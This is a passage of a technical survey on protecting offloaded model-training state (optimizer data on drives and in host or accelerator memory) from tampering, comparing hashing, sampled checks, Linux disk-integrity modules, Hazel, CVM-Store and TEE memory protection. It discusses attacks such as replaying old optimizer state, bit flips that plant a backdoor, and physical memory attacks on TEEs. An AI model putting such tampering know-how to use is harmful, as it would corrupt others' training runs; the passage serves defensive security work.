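The formula for $D$ assumes that the drive never reads and writes at the same time. Its predictions agree fairly well with a training step that Maurya and colleagues measured for a 40-billion-parameter model. Their drives read 6.9 GB/s and wrote 5.3 GB/s. DeepSpeed also stored the gradients on the drives, as 32-bit numbers, so the update phase had to read 640 GB and write 480 GB. The formula predicts 183 seconds for this phase, which took 213 seconds. It predicts 30 seconds for writing the 160 GB of gradients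 during the backward pass, and the whole pass took 28 seconds.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, each step reads 120 GB and writes 120 GB for the optimizer state alone. The next table uses transfer rates that the DeepSpeed team measured with DeepNVMe, including the rates for a single-drive workstation in DeepSpeed's tutorial. It also assumes that the whole machine can hash 32 GB/s, so hashing all 240 GB takes 7.5 seconds. The remaining values are calculated from the formulas.

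| Drives | Read and write rates | Transfer time | Added if serial | Added if overlapped | Hashing rate needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in a workstation | 3.69 and 3.18 GB/s | 70 s | 11% | 0% | 3.4 GB/s |
| Four PCIe Gen4 | 10 and 5 GB/s | 36 s | 21% | 0% | 6.7 GB/s |
| Four PCIe Gen5 | 27 and 11 GB/s | 15 s | 49% | 0% | 15.6 GB/s |
| Eight PCIe Gen5 | 48 and 26 GB/s | 7.1 s | 105% | 5% | 33.7 GB/s |

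The same function on the same processor adds 11% to transfer time with one drive and 105% with eight fast ones, because the transfer itself takes less time on the faster drives. NVMensure's percentages therefore apply to the machines in its tests, and a laboratory with faster drives could see a much higher overhead from the same code. Laboratories have good reason to add drives, since *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* found that training throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of drives, but each new drive also raises the hashing rate needed to keep up.

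If the machine hashes only 8 GB/s, hashing takes 30 seconds. On four Gen4 drives, a serial check would then add 83% to the transfer phase, while an overlapped check would add nothing. On eight Gen5 drives, even an overlapped check would make the transfer phase more than four times as long. Overlapping therefore helps much less once the processor hashes data more slowly than the drives transfer it.

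The overlap is never complete. After the last chunk arrives, the program must check it, update it and hash the new version, and by then the drive may have little left to read or write. DeepSpeed's default groups of a billion parameters contain 12 GB of optimizer state. Hashing 12 GB twice at 32 GB/s takes 0.75 seconds, which would add as much as 11% on eight Gen5 drives. With groups of 100 million parameters, the size Maurya and colleagues used, the hashing takes 0.075 seconds.

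For a model with 10 billion parameters, storing DeepSpeed's 32-bit gradients on the drive adds 40 GB of writes and 40 GB of reads to each step. This raises the amount of data to hash per step from 240 GB to 320 GB. Hashing 320 GB takes 10 seconds at 32 GB/s.

Larger batches can hide some or all of the overhead because, as Yin and Qian point out, the optimizer traffic per step does not depend on batch size. With enough examples, the GPU's computation takes longer than the transfers, so a system that runs both at once does not have to wait for the drive. The checks would then add no time either, provided that the CPU finishes hashing before the GPU finishes its work.

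### Hashing faster, or hashing less

Extra processor cores don't speed up a single MD5 or SHA-256 digest, because both algorithms have to process a message from beginning to end. A program can use more cores by dividing a tensor into pieces and hashing them separately. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets customers check whether a cloud provider fine-tuned a model as agreed. AFTUNE splits each tensor into chunks, hashes them in parallel on the accelerator and combines the results into one value.

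DeepNVMe already transfers data in 1 MiB blocks by default, and these would be convenient pieces to hash. A 4 GB chunk contains about 3,800 blocks, whose 16-byte digests take up only 61 KB in total. If one core hashes 2 GB/s (a rate chosen for illustration), four cores could keep up with the four Gen4 drives and 17 with the eight Gen5 drives.

These cores are often available. In the drive-offloaded runs by Maurya and colleagues, CPU cores sat idle during slow writes. Buffers may be scarcer than cores. Host memory in those runs had room for only three groups: one arriving, one being updated and one returning to the drive. A check keeps the group being updated in its buffer longer. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO-Infinity to move tens of terabytes through a few tens of gigabytes of reusable buffers, so a slow check can delay the next transfer even when the drive is ready.

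The GPUs are mostly idle while the CPU runs the optimizer, so they could also do the hashing, but the data would first have to be copied to them. On the two machines Maurya and colleagues used, data moved between host and GPU memory at 55 and 25 GB/s, so copying 240 GB would take 4.4 or 9.6 seconds. With eight Gen5 drives, the slower link would be a new bottleneck.

A faster function is another option, as long as it is still secure. amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists BLAKE3, SHA-256, SHA-512, SHA3-256, AES-GMAC and SipHash as the main candidates for hashing network traffic, which is a similar job. BLAKE3 and AES-GMAC are probably the most promising for offloaded tensors on a server with many cores and built-in AES instructions.

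Some drives can compute a CRC themselves. NVM Express' *Simplifying Data Integrity Checks Using Computational Storage in NVMe® Devices* describes how the manufacturer Solidigm does this to free the host's processor and memory. The check helps find worn-out flash cells, but it does little against an attacker, because a CRC is easy to forge and compromised firmware can report the expected value. The drive also can't detect errors that occur after data leaves it.

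The program doesn't have to check data that stays in trusted memory, so any method that reduces drive traffic also reduces hashing. MLP-Offload (Maurya et al.) updates the groups in reverse order in every other step. Each update therefore starts with the groups that were updated last, which are still in host memory and don't need to be read from the drive. MLP-Offload also keeps the 16-bit gradients in host memory and converts them to 32 bits just before the update. For 10 billion parameters, this avoids writing 40 GB to the drive and reading it back, which would save 2.5 seconds of hashing at 32 GB/s. MLP-Offload makes these changes for speed, and the program can skip the checks only if the attacker can't alter host memory.

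### Checking a random sample

The program could also check only some of the blocks. Suppose there are $n$ blocks, the attacker has altered $k$ of them, and the program checks $m$ at random. The probability that it finds at least one altered block is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\approx 1-(1-f)^k,\qquad f=\frac{m}{n}.$$

The fraction is the chance that all $m$ checked blocks come from the $n-k$ unaltered ones. The approximation is very close when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. 120 GB of optimizer state contains about 114,000 blocks of 1 MiB.

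| Share checked | 1 altered block | 10 altered blocks | 100 altered blocks | Altered blocks needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 459 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 44 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Practically 100% | 7 |

A 10% sample would almost certainly reveal an attack like NVMevade's mode 1 or 2 if the attack flips bits throughout the files. It would probably miss an attack on a single block. A 1 MiB block contains 262,144 32-bit numbers, and a single enormous value can make a gradient overflow. DeepVenom needed at least 11 bit flips to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. A 10% sample would miss an attack that altered 11 weights 31% of the time if each weight were in a different block, and 90% of the time if all were in the same block.

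Random checks are more likely to catch an attacker who has to tamper repeatedly. If the attacker alters one block in every step and the program checks a new random 10% of blocks each time, it detects the tampering after 10 steps on average, and within 44 steps in 99% of cases. An attacker who wants to hold a tensor's master weights at an old value has to restore them before every update, so random checks would soon catch this. A single replay of an empty second moment is much more dangerous because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

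For the same amount of hashing, sampling smaller blocks is more likely to detect a replayed tensor. If an attacker replays one 80 MB tensor and the program checks a random 10% of all tensors, it has a 10% chance of detecting the replay. If it checks 10% of all 1 MiB blocks instead, the chance rises to 99.97%, because the tensor contains about 76 blocks. Jin and colleagues note the same advantage for AFTUNE, which divides a training run into blocks of layers and steps and recomputes a random selection of them. An attacker can counter this by concentrating the changes in a single block.

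Checking a sample of blocks saves more time if the program selects them before writing. If it selects them only when reading, it must hash every block it writes, because any of them might be in the sample. With 10% checked, it hashes 120 GB on writing and 12 GB on reading, which takes 4.1 seconds at 32 GB/s, compared with 7.5 seconds for checking every block. If it selects the blocks before writing and stores the selection, it hashes 12 GB each way, which takes 0.75 seconds, but the selection must stay secret for as long as the data is on the drive. AFTUNE has to select the blocks after writing, because the provider computes the hashes and must not know which blocks the customer will check.

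In both cases the random numbers must be unpredictable. A program that always checked the first part of each file would protect only that part. The checking program should not derive the selection from the seeds in the training state either, because an attacker may be able to read those from a checkpoint.

Recovery is harder when the program checks only a sample of the data. A full check catches altered data at its first use, but by the time a sampled check fails, it may have missed other changes in earlier steps. If the attacker has altered at least one block in every step since the attack began, then at a 10% sampling rate, a checkpoint from 44 steps earlier has a 99% chance of being clean. If the attacker altered data less often, even an older checkpoint may contain damage.

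### Using data before its check has finished

A program can also let the optimizer start as soon as a chunk arrives and finish the check later. This moves the hashing to times when the processor would otherwise be idle, such as the forward and backward passes, but doesn't reduce the amount of it. The program has to keep an unchanged copy of the data it read, because Adam normally overwrites the buffer with the new values. Delaying the checks for the whole optimizer state until the next forward pass would take 120 GB of extra host memory for the example model, and a laboratory that offloads to drives because it is short of memory is unlikely to have that much to spare. Delaying them by one group of 100 million parameters would take only 1.2 GB.

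If a late check fails, the program has to undo what the bad data caused. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a proposal for verifying training without trusting whoever runs it, shows how to take back an update that someone challenges afterwards. The program keeps the change $\Delta_i$ that the update made to the weights $\theta_i$, and a copy of the old optimizer state in host memory. It recovers the old weights as

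$$\theta_i=\theta_{i+1}-\Delta_i$$

and reloads the old optimizer state. This works when the starting values were correct and only the update is in doubt. After tampering on the drive, the starting values themselves are wrong. If an attacker changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.55 before the program read it, subtracting the update returns 0.55. Unless there is another copy of the correct value, the run has to go back to a checkpoint.

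An immediate check usually ends the same way, because the correct data is already gone. Its main advantage is that the program can reread the chunk after a temporary transfer fault and continue normally. A late check catches such a fault only after the optimizer has used the bad data, so the program loses at least one update. Bad weights also affect the whole model's gradients in the next step, which spreads the damage beyond the original chunk.

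The extra loss from checking late is small if the delay is only a few steps, but the program has to complete every outstanding check before it saves a checkpoint. Otherwise, it could write damaged weights into the checkpoint with a valid tag, and a restarted run would accept them.

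## Protection in the storage layer: Linux disk integrity and networked drives

A laboratory can also leave DeepSpeed unchanged and protect the drive beneath it. The Linux device mapper presents a virtual drive to the file system and processes every block on its way to and from the real drive. DeepSpeed reads and writes ordinary files, while a device-mapper module encrypts the blocks or checks their tags. The module also protects checkpoints and datasets on the same drive.

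Tags computed in the storage layer don't stop the attacker in NVMevade. The attacker's process writes to the offload directory through the file system, just as DeepSpeed does, so the storage layer computes valid tags for the altered data. Chakraborti, Jain and colleagues acknowledge in *dm-x* that their module can't distinguish a compromised program's writes from legitimate ones. Storage-layer tags can detect tampering by someone who reaches the data from below the operating system, for example through the drive's firmware or the network. If the whole operating system runs inside a TEE, they can also detect tampering by the host's administrator. A check inside the training program, like NVMensure's, detects tampering by both a malicious process and a malicious drive, but only in the files it covers.

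### What dm-crypt, dm-integrity and dm-x guarantee

| Setup | Keeps data secret | Detects altered data | Detects old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| dm-crypt in its usual mode | Yes | No | No |
| dm-integrity with a CRC | No | Only accidental damage | No |
| dm-integrity with HMAC | No | Yes | No |
| dm-crypt and dm-integrity together | Yes | Yes | No |
| dm-x | No | Yes | Yes |

dm-crypt normally encrypts each sector, the smallest unit a drive reads or writes, into the same number of bytes, which leaves no room for a tag. In the common AES-XTS mode, changing one encrypted bit turns the surrounding 16 bytes into random data when the program reads them. Those 16 bytes could hold four 32-bit master weights. About 44% of random 32-bit patterns are too large for FP16 or aren't finite numbers, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the four weights would overflow (calculated from the number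 format, not measured). Encryption alone therefore doesn't prevent the overflow attack in NVMevade. It doesn't prevent replay either, because an old sector decrypts correctly if the attacker puts it back in the same place.

dm-integrity provides the missing space for tags. It can compute a CRC or an HMAC itself, or it can store the tags and nonces that dm-crypt produces in an authenticated mode, an option that the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-crypt* page describes. In the combined setup the tag also covers the sector number. If a check fails, the program receives a read error instead of the data.

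An old sector restored along with its old tag still passes the integrity check in the design described in *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018). They deliberately left out replay protection so that the design would work on ordinary hardware without extra trusted storage.

The choice of cipher matters for offloading because dm-crypt's authenticated modes use a new random nonce for every sector they write. With AES-GCM's 96-bit nonces, the 10-billion-parameter example would reach NIST's limit for one key after 146 steps, and an encrypted volume normally keeps its key for much longer than that. Brož and colleagues recommend random nonces of at least 128 bits, which is the length used by AEGIS-128, a newer cipher that encrypts and authenticates in one operation. For the same probability of repeating a nonce,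 AEGIS-128 raises the limit to about $2^{48}$ sectors, or nearly 10 million steps.

dm-x detects old data because it maintains a Merkle tree over the whole drive. It needs only 64 bytes of trusted storage, 32 for the root hash and 32 for a key. Each tree node fills a 4 KiB block with 128 hashes, so the tree for a 2 TB drive has five levels and takes up less than 0.8% of the space. dm-x doesn't encrypt, but users can combine it with dm-crypt.

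### Why tags cost extra reads and writes

An ordinary 4,096-byte sector has no space for a tag, so dm-integrity stores the tags in separate areas between the data. To read a sector, it also has to fetch the tag, unless the tag is already in memory. To write a sector, it has to read a block of tags, change one and write the block back. One block holds the tags of many neighboring sectors, so large sequential transfers need little extra traffic, less than 1% with 32 bytes per sector for the tag and nonce. For small random writes, the tag traffic can exceed the data traffic.

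If the computer crashes after writing a sector but before writing its tag, the two no longer match, and the next read of that sector fails even though nobody has tampered with it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page, the module normally prevents this with a journal. It writes the data and tags to a reserved area, marks that entry as complete, and then copies everything to its final place. After a crash, it copies complete entries again and ignores incomplete ones.

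The journal therefore writes every byte to the drive twice. In a benchmark accompanying a kernel change, hosted by the Linux distribution Manjaro, a SATA drive wrote 248 MB/s without protection and 123 MB/s with the journal. In the 10-billion-parameter example, the journal would increase writes per step from 120 GB to 240 GB. On four PCIe Gen4 drives, this would raise the transfer time from 36 to 60 seconds, not counting hashing.

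Scratch files don't need a journal, so a laboratory could put them on a separate volume without one and reformat that volume after a crash. Checkpoints would stay on a volume with a journal.

dm-integrity also has a bitmap mode, which reached 223 MB/s in the same benchmark. It marks regions with unfinished writes and recalculates their tags after a crash. This is risky if someone may be tampering with the drive, because an attacker could alter a marked region during the crash and the module would then give the altered data a valid tag. For similar reasons, the kernel by default refuses to recalculate the tags of a volume protected with HMAC.

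Some enterprise drives avoid the problem by providing 64 extra bytes with each 4,096-byte sector. The drive writes the sector and its extra bytes together, so no journal is needed. Linux has been able to store tags there since kernel 6.11, according to the version 2.8.0 release notes of Cryptsetup, the standard tool for setting up encrypted drives. The notes still describe authenticated disk encryption as experimental. Cryptsetup 2.8.8 later fixed a weakness in dm-integrity's HMAC mode that could let someone wipe part of a drive if the user had enabled TRIM, the command that tells a drive which sectors are no longer in use.

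dm-x has a journal too, but it records only the old and new hash of each sector. After a crash, it checks which of the two the sector matches and repairs the tree accordingly. The journal and tree together added only 1.8% to the amount of data written.

### Measured losses on slow and fast drives

Chrapek and colleagues report that dm-x reduced throughput by 54% for sequential reads and 63% for sequential writes. The tests used a consumer SSD that reached at most 280 MB/s for reads and 240 MB/s for writes, so about 129 and 89 MB/s remained. The 2017 summary by Chakraborti and colleagues gives a lower overhead of 6–35% on local drives, and a negligible one on Amazon's network storage, where the network was the bottleneck. The 54% and 63% figures probably come from the 2017 paper's chart of sequential SSD throughput. Chrapek and colleagues attribute the losses to dm-x combined with dm-crypt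 and dm-integrity, but the 2017 benchmarks tested the modules separately, and their dm-integrity was an older module with the same name.

These percentages are a poor guide to current hardware. The tests ran on a two-core, laptop-class machine, and hashing took up much of its processor time during sequential reads. To keep up with drives that read 10 GB/s, dm-x would have to check data almost 80 times as fast as it did in those tests. In *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks*, Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues later improved the design by adapting the hash tree to patterns in the workload, and they report up to 2.2 times the throughput of earlier trees. If that gain depends on some blocks being used more often than others, it would be small for offloaded optimizer state, because the training program uses every block once per step.

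More recent measurements of dm-crypt come from Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-STORE*. They read from a fast PCIe Gen5 drive in an ordinary virtual machine and in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole operating system:

| Protection | Read rate, ordinary VM | Read rate, confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s |
| AES-XTS, encryption only | 10.3 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s |
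| AES-XTS with SHA-256 tags | 5.9 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s |
| AEGIS-128 | 8.1 GB/s | 5.1 GB/s |

None of these setups detects replay, yet authenticated encryption reduced the read rate by 39–56% in the ordinary VM and 23–37% in the confidential one. The confidential VM was slow even without encryption. A drive can't write directly into the VM's protected memory, so the operating system has to copy all data through an unprotected buffer.

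### Hazel: dividing the work between client and storage server

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA developed Hazel to protect drives in a storage server that many computers share over a network. dm-x is hard to use there because every computer that writes to a drive would have to update the same tree. Hazel instead runs one service near the training program to encrypt the data and another on the storage server to maintain the tree. A third service, the key broker, gives out keys and counters.

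Before any data moves, the services attest to each other. The broker then derives the drive keys, so the user's master key never leaves the broker. It also leases the client a range of counter values to use as nonces, enough for 1 TB of writes. Two clients never receive the same range, so they don't need to coordinate each write. In the 10-billion-parameter example, a client would need a new lease about every eight steps. Leasing avoids the restored-counter problem in AES-GCM, because loading an old checkpoint doesn't reset the broker's records.

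A write then proceeds as follows:

1. The client's service encrypts each 4 KiB sector with AES-GCM and puts the tag and nonce in the 64 bytes of metadata that the drive stores with the sector. It also adds a short keyed hash of the nonce and a message counter, so that nobody can replay an old request on the network.
2. The server checks that hash and notes the sector's old and new nonces in a small non-volatile memory.
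3. The drive writes the sector and its metadata together, so Hazel needs no journal.
4. The server reports the write as complete, although the tree doesn't include it yet.
5. Background threads update the tree and finally its root.

If the server crashes between steps 4 and 5, it can use the recorded nonces to bring the tree up to date. Hazel allows only one write to a sector at a time, because otherwise the drive and the tree might apply two writes in different orders. Updating the tree late greatly reduces the delay for each write.

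Hazel's tree covers the nonces, as a Bonsai Merkle tree does, and Hazel stores the tree's lowest level on the drive. Each 4 KiB metadata sector lists the nonces of 340 data sectors, and the server keeps only the hashes of these lists and the levels above them in memory. For a 1 PB drive, this part of the tree takes 12.3 GB of memory, compared with 3.9 TB for a complete tree. For the 160 GB of training state in the example, it would take about 2 MB.

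Reads have a fast path. When the server writes a sector, it stores in the metadata an authenticated value that links the sector's nonce to the current hash of its list. When it reads the sector back, it compares that value with the hash in memory. If they match, no other sector on the list has changed since the write, and the server needs no further data from the drive. If they don't match, another sector on the list may simply have changed, so the server fetches the whole list, checks it against the tree and looks up the correct nonce.

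### What users of Hazel have to trust

With dm-x, users have to trust the client computer and the place where it keeps 64 bytes. With Hazel, they have to trust the client's service, the service on the storage server, the key broker, the TEEs in which all of these run, and the non-volatile memory that holds the tree's root and the unfinished writes.

The storage server is the most significant addition because it performs the freshness check. An attacker who took over its service could return old sectors with valid tags, but couldn't read or forge the data, because only the client's service needs the encryption keys.

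Hazel also needs drives that can store 64 bytes of metadata per sector, which many can't. In the prototype, the client's service ran on an NVIDIA BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor and encryption circuits. A TEE needs a protected connection to such a card, and Sommer and colleagues note that the hardware for this is not yet widely available. Hazel can also run on an ordinary processor, but Chrapek and colleagues didn't measure that version.

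### Hazel's results and offloaded optimizer state

The tests used one client and one storage server with a single drive, connected by a 100 Gbit/s link. The table shows the loss of throughput compared with the same hardware without protection. For small requests, it shows the loss of operations per second instead, with enough processor cores in use.

| Test | Loss with full protection |
|---|---|
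| Large reads | 1–2% |
| Large writes | 3% |
| Small sequential writes | Less than 1% |
| Small random writes | 66% |
| IO500, a mixed benchmark for supercomputer storage | 6.3% on average |
| MLPerf Storage, a benchmark for training data | 1–2% |

Small random writes are slow because each one usually needs a different list of nonces from the previous write. The server then has to write one list back to the drive and read another before writing the data, so it makes three transfers instead of one.

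The MLPerf Storage benchmark tests reading training examples rather than saving training state. It simulated GPUs reading data for two image models, with five passes through each dataset. For ResNet-50, 16 simulated H100s read 2,557 files of 137 MB, and for UNet3D, one simulated H100 read 3,500 files of 140 MB. The benchmark trained no model and wrote very little data. Chrapek and colleagues point out that this is the best case for Hazel, because data that nobody rewrites always qualifies for the fast path.

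An optimizer writes as much as it reads. The results for large transfers are therefore a better guide, since DeepSpeed moves its optimizer state in long sequential runs. If reads took 2% longer and writes 3% longer, the 36-second transfer on four Gen4 drives would take about one second more. (This estimate combines two separate tests, and Chrapek and colleagues didn't measure offloading.)

The fast path would often fail for optimizer state, but this should matter little. A list covers 340 sectors, or 1.39 MB, while DeepSpeed's storage library writes 1 MiB blocks by default. Many lists would therefore cover parts of two blocks, and writing the second block would make the values stored with the first out of date. In a test where no sector qualified for the fast path, the throughput of large reads fell by only about 1%, because one list serves hundreds of sectors.

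The estimate does not apply to every kind of training. A program that updates only the embeddings of words in the current batch writes many small pieces of data to scattered locations, which is much closer to the 66% case. Faster storage could also exceed the network's capacity. Eight Gen5 drives read 48 GB/s, or 384 Gbit/s, almost four times the speed of the link in these tests. The description of the test machines includes no TEE, so the results probably leave out the slowdown that a TEE adds to drive access.

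### CVM-Store: encrypting while the data moves

CVM-Store, which Sommer and colleagues published in October 2026, protects a local drive that a confidential virtual machine uses directly. It keeps data secret and detects data that has been altered or replaced with an older version. Programs must be modified to call its library, because it doesn't provide a virtual drive that they could use unchanged. The library offers a key-value store for large objects, a log, and a file system for files that never change once written.

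The CVM-Store library avoids most of the delay in the earlier table by bypassing the operating system's storage software. Data has to be copied through an unprotected buffer anyway, so the library encrypts it during that copy and decrypts it on the way back. It also encrypts one piece while the drive transfers another. Its cipher, AEGIS-128X4, processed 26 GB/s on the test machine, about six times as fast as AES-256-GCM.

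In a test that read and wrote 256 GB, full protection increased the running time by 0.4–0.9%. Sommer and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time. When encryption and transfer did not overlap, the test took 70–76% longer than with no protection. It took 59–68% longer with the operating system's driver and 19–21% longer with AES-256-GCM. The overlap mattered even more than the choice of cipher, as the calculations for NVMensure would suggest for fast drives.

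Using one processor core, CVM-Store wrote objects of at least 64 MB at about 99% of the drive's full speed and read them at 81–99% of it. In a checkpoint test with a 105 GB Llama 3 8B model, it saved data at about 6.5 GB/s, the same rate as an ordinary file system without encryption in the same kind of VM. It performed worse with small files, reaching only 29% of the ordinary file system's throughput in a simulated mail server.

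The test most similar to optimizer offloading ran an equal mix of reads and updates on the key-value store. For objects of 256 MB and 1 GB, reads ran at 94–98% of the drive's full speed and updates at 99%. An optimizer that reads a group of parameters and then replaces the whole group would access the drive in much the same way. However, neither this test nor the checkpoint test included GPU computation.

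The key-value store keeps a version number for each object in protected memory so that it can detect old data during a run. CVM-Store also periodically records its latest state with a trusted counter service outside the machine, which lets it recognize old data after a restart. An attacker who forces a restart can make the program lose the changes since the last recorded state, but can't pass off an older state as current. Sommer and colleagues simulated the service with a delay of 5 milliseconds. Contacting it after every operation added 7–10% to the running time, while contacting it about every 280 milliseconds added around 2.5% for the file system and the log.

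The program would have to record its state regularly, even for scratch data, because CVM-Store writes each update to a new place and deletes the old version only after the state is next recorded. At 120 GB per step, old versions would fill the 3.8 TB test drive in about 30 steps. Recording the state once per step would prevent this, and the 5-millisecond delay is negligible in a step that takes many seconds.

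To use CVM-Store, DeepSpeed's storage library would have to replace its file operations with calls to the key-value store. The key-value store always reads whole objects, so DeepSpeed could no longer read part of a file. Direct transfers between the drive and the GPU wouldn't work either, because the processor has to decrypt the data first.

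## State in host or accelerator memory: version numbers and tags for whole tensors

Training state in host memory is exposed to much the same tampering as training state on a drive. With ZeRO-Offload, the gradients, master weights and moments are in memory modules outside the processor. Someone with access to the machine can tap the memory bus by putting a device between a module and its slot. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host, controls which physical memory each virtual machine uses, so it could point one of the training program's addresses at an old copy of the data without any extra equipment.

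An accelerator's memory is equally exposed if its memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board. NVIDIA's large training GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, where the wiring is much harder to reach.

A training program can check a file whenever it reads one, but it can't check every access to main memory. The processor's hardware has to do that, and it checks memory in cache lines, the 64-byte blocks in which processors usually move data to and from memory.

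### What current processors guarantee

The first version of Intel's SGX protected memory from host software and from attackers with access to the memory bus. It encrypted each cache line with a counter that increased at every write, added a tag, and protected the counters with a Merkle tree whose root stayed on the chip. The overhead of the counters and tree limited the protected area to 128–256 MB (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022, *Seculator*). The 120 GB of optimizer state in the 10-billion-parameter example is hundreds of times larger. Intel dropped this version from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors. The server version of SGX protects up to 512 GB, but it encrypts the data without counters, tags or a tree.

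| System | Protection of memory contents | Replay by the host's software | Replay on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Encryption with counters, tags and a tree | Blocked | Detected |
| Server SGX | Encryption | Blocked | Not detected |
| Intel TDX | Encryption, optionally with a 28-bit tag per line | Blocked | Not detected |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Encryption | Blocked or detected | Not detected |
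| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | None needed if the package is secure | Blocked | Assumed impossible inside the package |

SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, stops the hypervisor with a table of page owners. Each 4 KiB page of memory has a 16-byte entry that identifies the virtual machine that owns the page and the address at which that machine should see it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how this prevents replay. Suppose the hypervisor wants a training program to read old master weights:

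1. It tries to write the old encrypted data into the program's page. The processor blocks the write because the page belongs to the virtual machine.
2. It points the program's address at a different page that holds the old data. The entry for that page doesn't match, so the program's next access causes a fault.
3. It changes the entry to match. The processor then automatically marks the page as not yet accepted by the virtual machine, and the next access again causes a fault.

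After such a fault, the virtual machine has to stop. If it accepted the page a second time, the hypervisor could switch between the old and new pages unnoticed.

The table takes up only 0.4% of memory because it contains no tags or version numbers for the data, so it doesn't protect against someone who changes the data in the memory module. An old line put back in its place decrypts correctly, and an altered line decrypts to random numbers, as with dm-crypt's usual mode. Asad and colleagues expect the program's own integrity checks to catch these, but a training program without such checks would use them as weights. AMD's threat model excludes such physical attacks.

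Intel TDX, the equivalent for Intel processors, also controls which memory a virtual machine sees. Its optional tag detects altered lines but does not cover a version number, so an old line with its old tag still passes the check.

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs instead rely on the chip package to protect their memory. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker controls the host's software and can tap the links between chips, but can't reach the GPU's memory. All data that crosses PCIe, or NVLink between GPUs, must be encrypted and authenticated with AES-GCM.

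### Physical attacks on memory encryption

Three recent attacks, BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that physical access to the memory of current TEEs is a practical threat. BadRAM and Battering RAM both created aliases, where two of the processor's addresses lead to the same memory location. This undermines SEV-SNP's table, which assumes that each entry describes a separate page. AMD responded to BadRAM by adding a check for aliases when the machine starts, and the attestation report includes the result. Battering RAM evaded such checks with an inexpensive device for DDR4 memory.

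The TEE.fail attack works on the newer DDR5 memory and extracts secrets by observing encrypted data on the bus. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack recovered a key that Intel TDX uses for attestation. It also got around an AMD feature that hides encrypted data from the hypervisor.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to deterministic encryption, which produces the same encrypted data whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address. Early SGX resisted such attacks because its encryption also depended on a value that changed with every write. Restoring that property requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

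The attacker has to install a device in the machine, which is difficult in a well-guarded data center. But the damage can extend beyond that machine. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker could pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine TEE, and a user who trusted it would hand over the keys for encrypting and authenticating training state. Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP, that extracted the secret from which AMD's attestation keys are derived.

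### The overhead of protecting every cache line

Restoring early SGX's protection for all of memory would take a lot of memory. A 56-bit version number takes up 7 bytes for every 64-byte line, or 11%. For 120 GB of optimizer state, the version numbers take up about 13 GB and the 56-bit tags another 13 GB, and the tree adds to that.

The extra memory traffic especially slows the optimizer. For each parameter, Adam reads a gradient, a weight and two moments, then writes back the weight and moments. This moves about 28 bytes if all the values are 32-bit, for only a dozen or so calculations. When Han and colleagues simulated Adam on a CPU with SGX-like protection, it ran up to 3.7 times slower than without the protection. Adding threads helped less and less because memory had become the bottleneck.

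An accelerator slows down less because it does more calculations with each number it loads. Hua and colleagues simulated similar protection on an accelerator for image networks and found that it increased memory traffic in training by 34% on average and running time by 24%.

### MgX: version numbers from the state of the accelerator

In MgX, the design by Hua and colleagues, the accelerator calculates each version number instead of storing it in memory. It uses two counters and the number of the layer it is working on. The first counter rises with every training iteration and the second with every weight update.

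Take layer 12 of a network in iteration 500, after 499 updates:

1. **Forward pass.** The accelerator reads the layer's weights and expects version 499. It reads the activations from layer 11 and expects version 500-11, which combines the iteration and the layer. It writes layer 12's own activations with version 500-12.
2. **Backward pass through layer 13.** The accelerator computes the gradient with respect to layer 12's activations and writes it with version 500-12. The activations already have the same number, but this is safe because they are at a different address.
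3. **Backward pass through layer 12.** The accelerator reads that gradient, the saved activations from layer 11 and the weights, and expects versions 500-12, 500-11 and 499. It writes the gradient for layer 11's activations with version 500-11.
4. **Weight update.** The accelerator computes the new weights of layer 12 and writes them with version 500.

The weight counter can rise to 500 only when every layer has its new weights, because the layers still waiting for their backward pass have version 499. If an attacker returns layer 12's activations from the previous iteration, their tag covers version 499-12 and the check fails, as it does for old weights.

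If a layer writes partial results to memory before its final ones, as with accumulated gradients, each write needs its own version number. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the iteration, the numbers don't repeat for $2^{56}$ iterations, after which the accelerator needs a new key.

MgX also uses fewer tags. The accelerator reads and writes several kilobytes at a time, so one 8-byte tag can cover 1 KB of data, a storage overhead of 0.8%.

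Hua and colleagues used a simple update rule without moments. Adam's moments could use the weight counter too. But in ZeRO-Offload, the CPU updates the moments in host memory, and an ordinary CPU has no built-in way to track layers or iterations.

### SoftVN: version numbers from the program

Han and colleagues' SoftVN brings version numbers for whole tensors to the CPU. The program declares where each tensor is and which version it is writing, and the compiler turns these declarations into instructions. The processor keeps the declarations in a small table on the chip, so it doesn't have to fetch version numbers from memory.

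For large language models, Han and colleagues consider this design too hard to program by hand. A wrong declaration could reuse a version number, which would repeat a nonce and allow replay.

A larger table also slows down the whole program, because the processor checks the table during every cache access. When several cores work on parts of the same tensor, each core needs its own entry.

### TensorTEE: finding tensors in the access pattern

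TensorTEE's hardware detects tensors itself, so existing training programs don't need to declare them. The CPU's memory controller monitors the virtual addresses that the cores request, because a tensor can be scattered across many pages of physical memory and caching changes the order in which requests reach memory.

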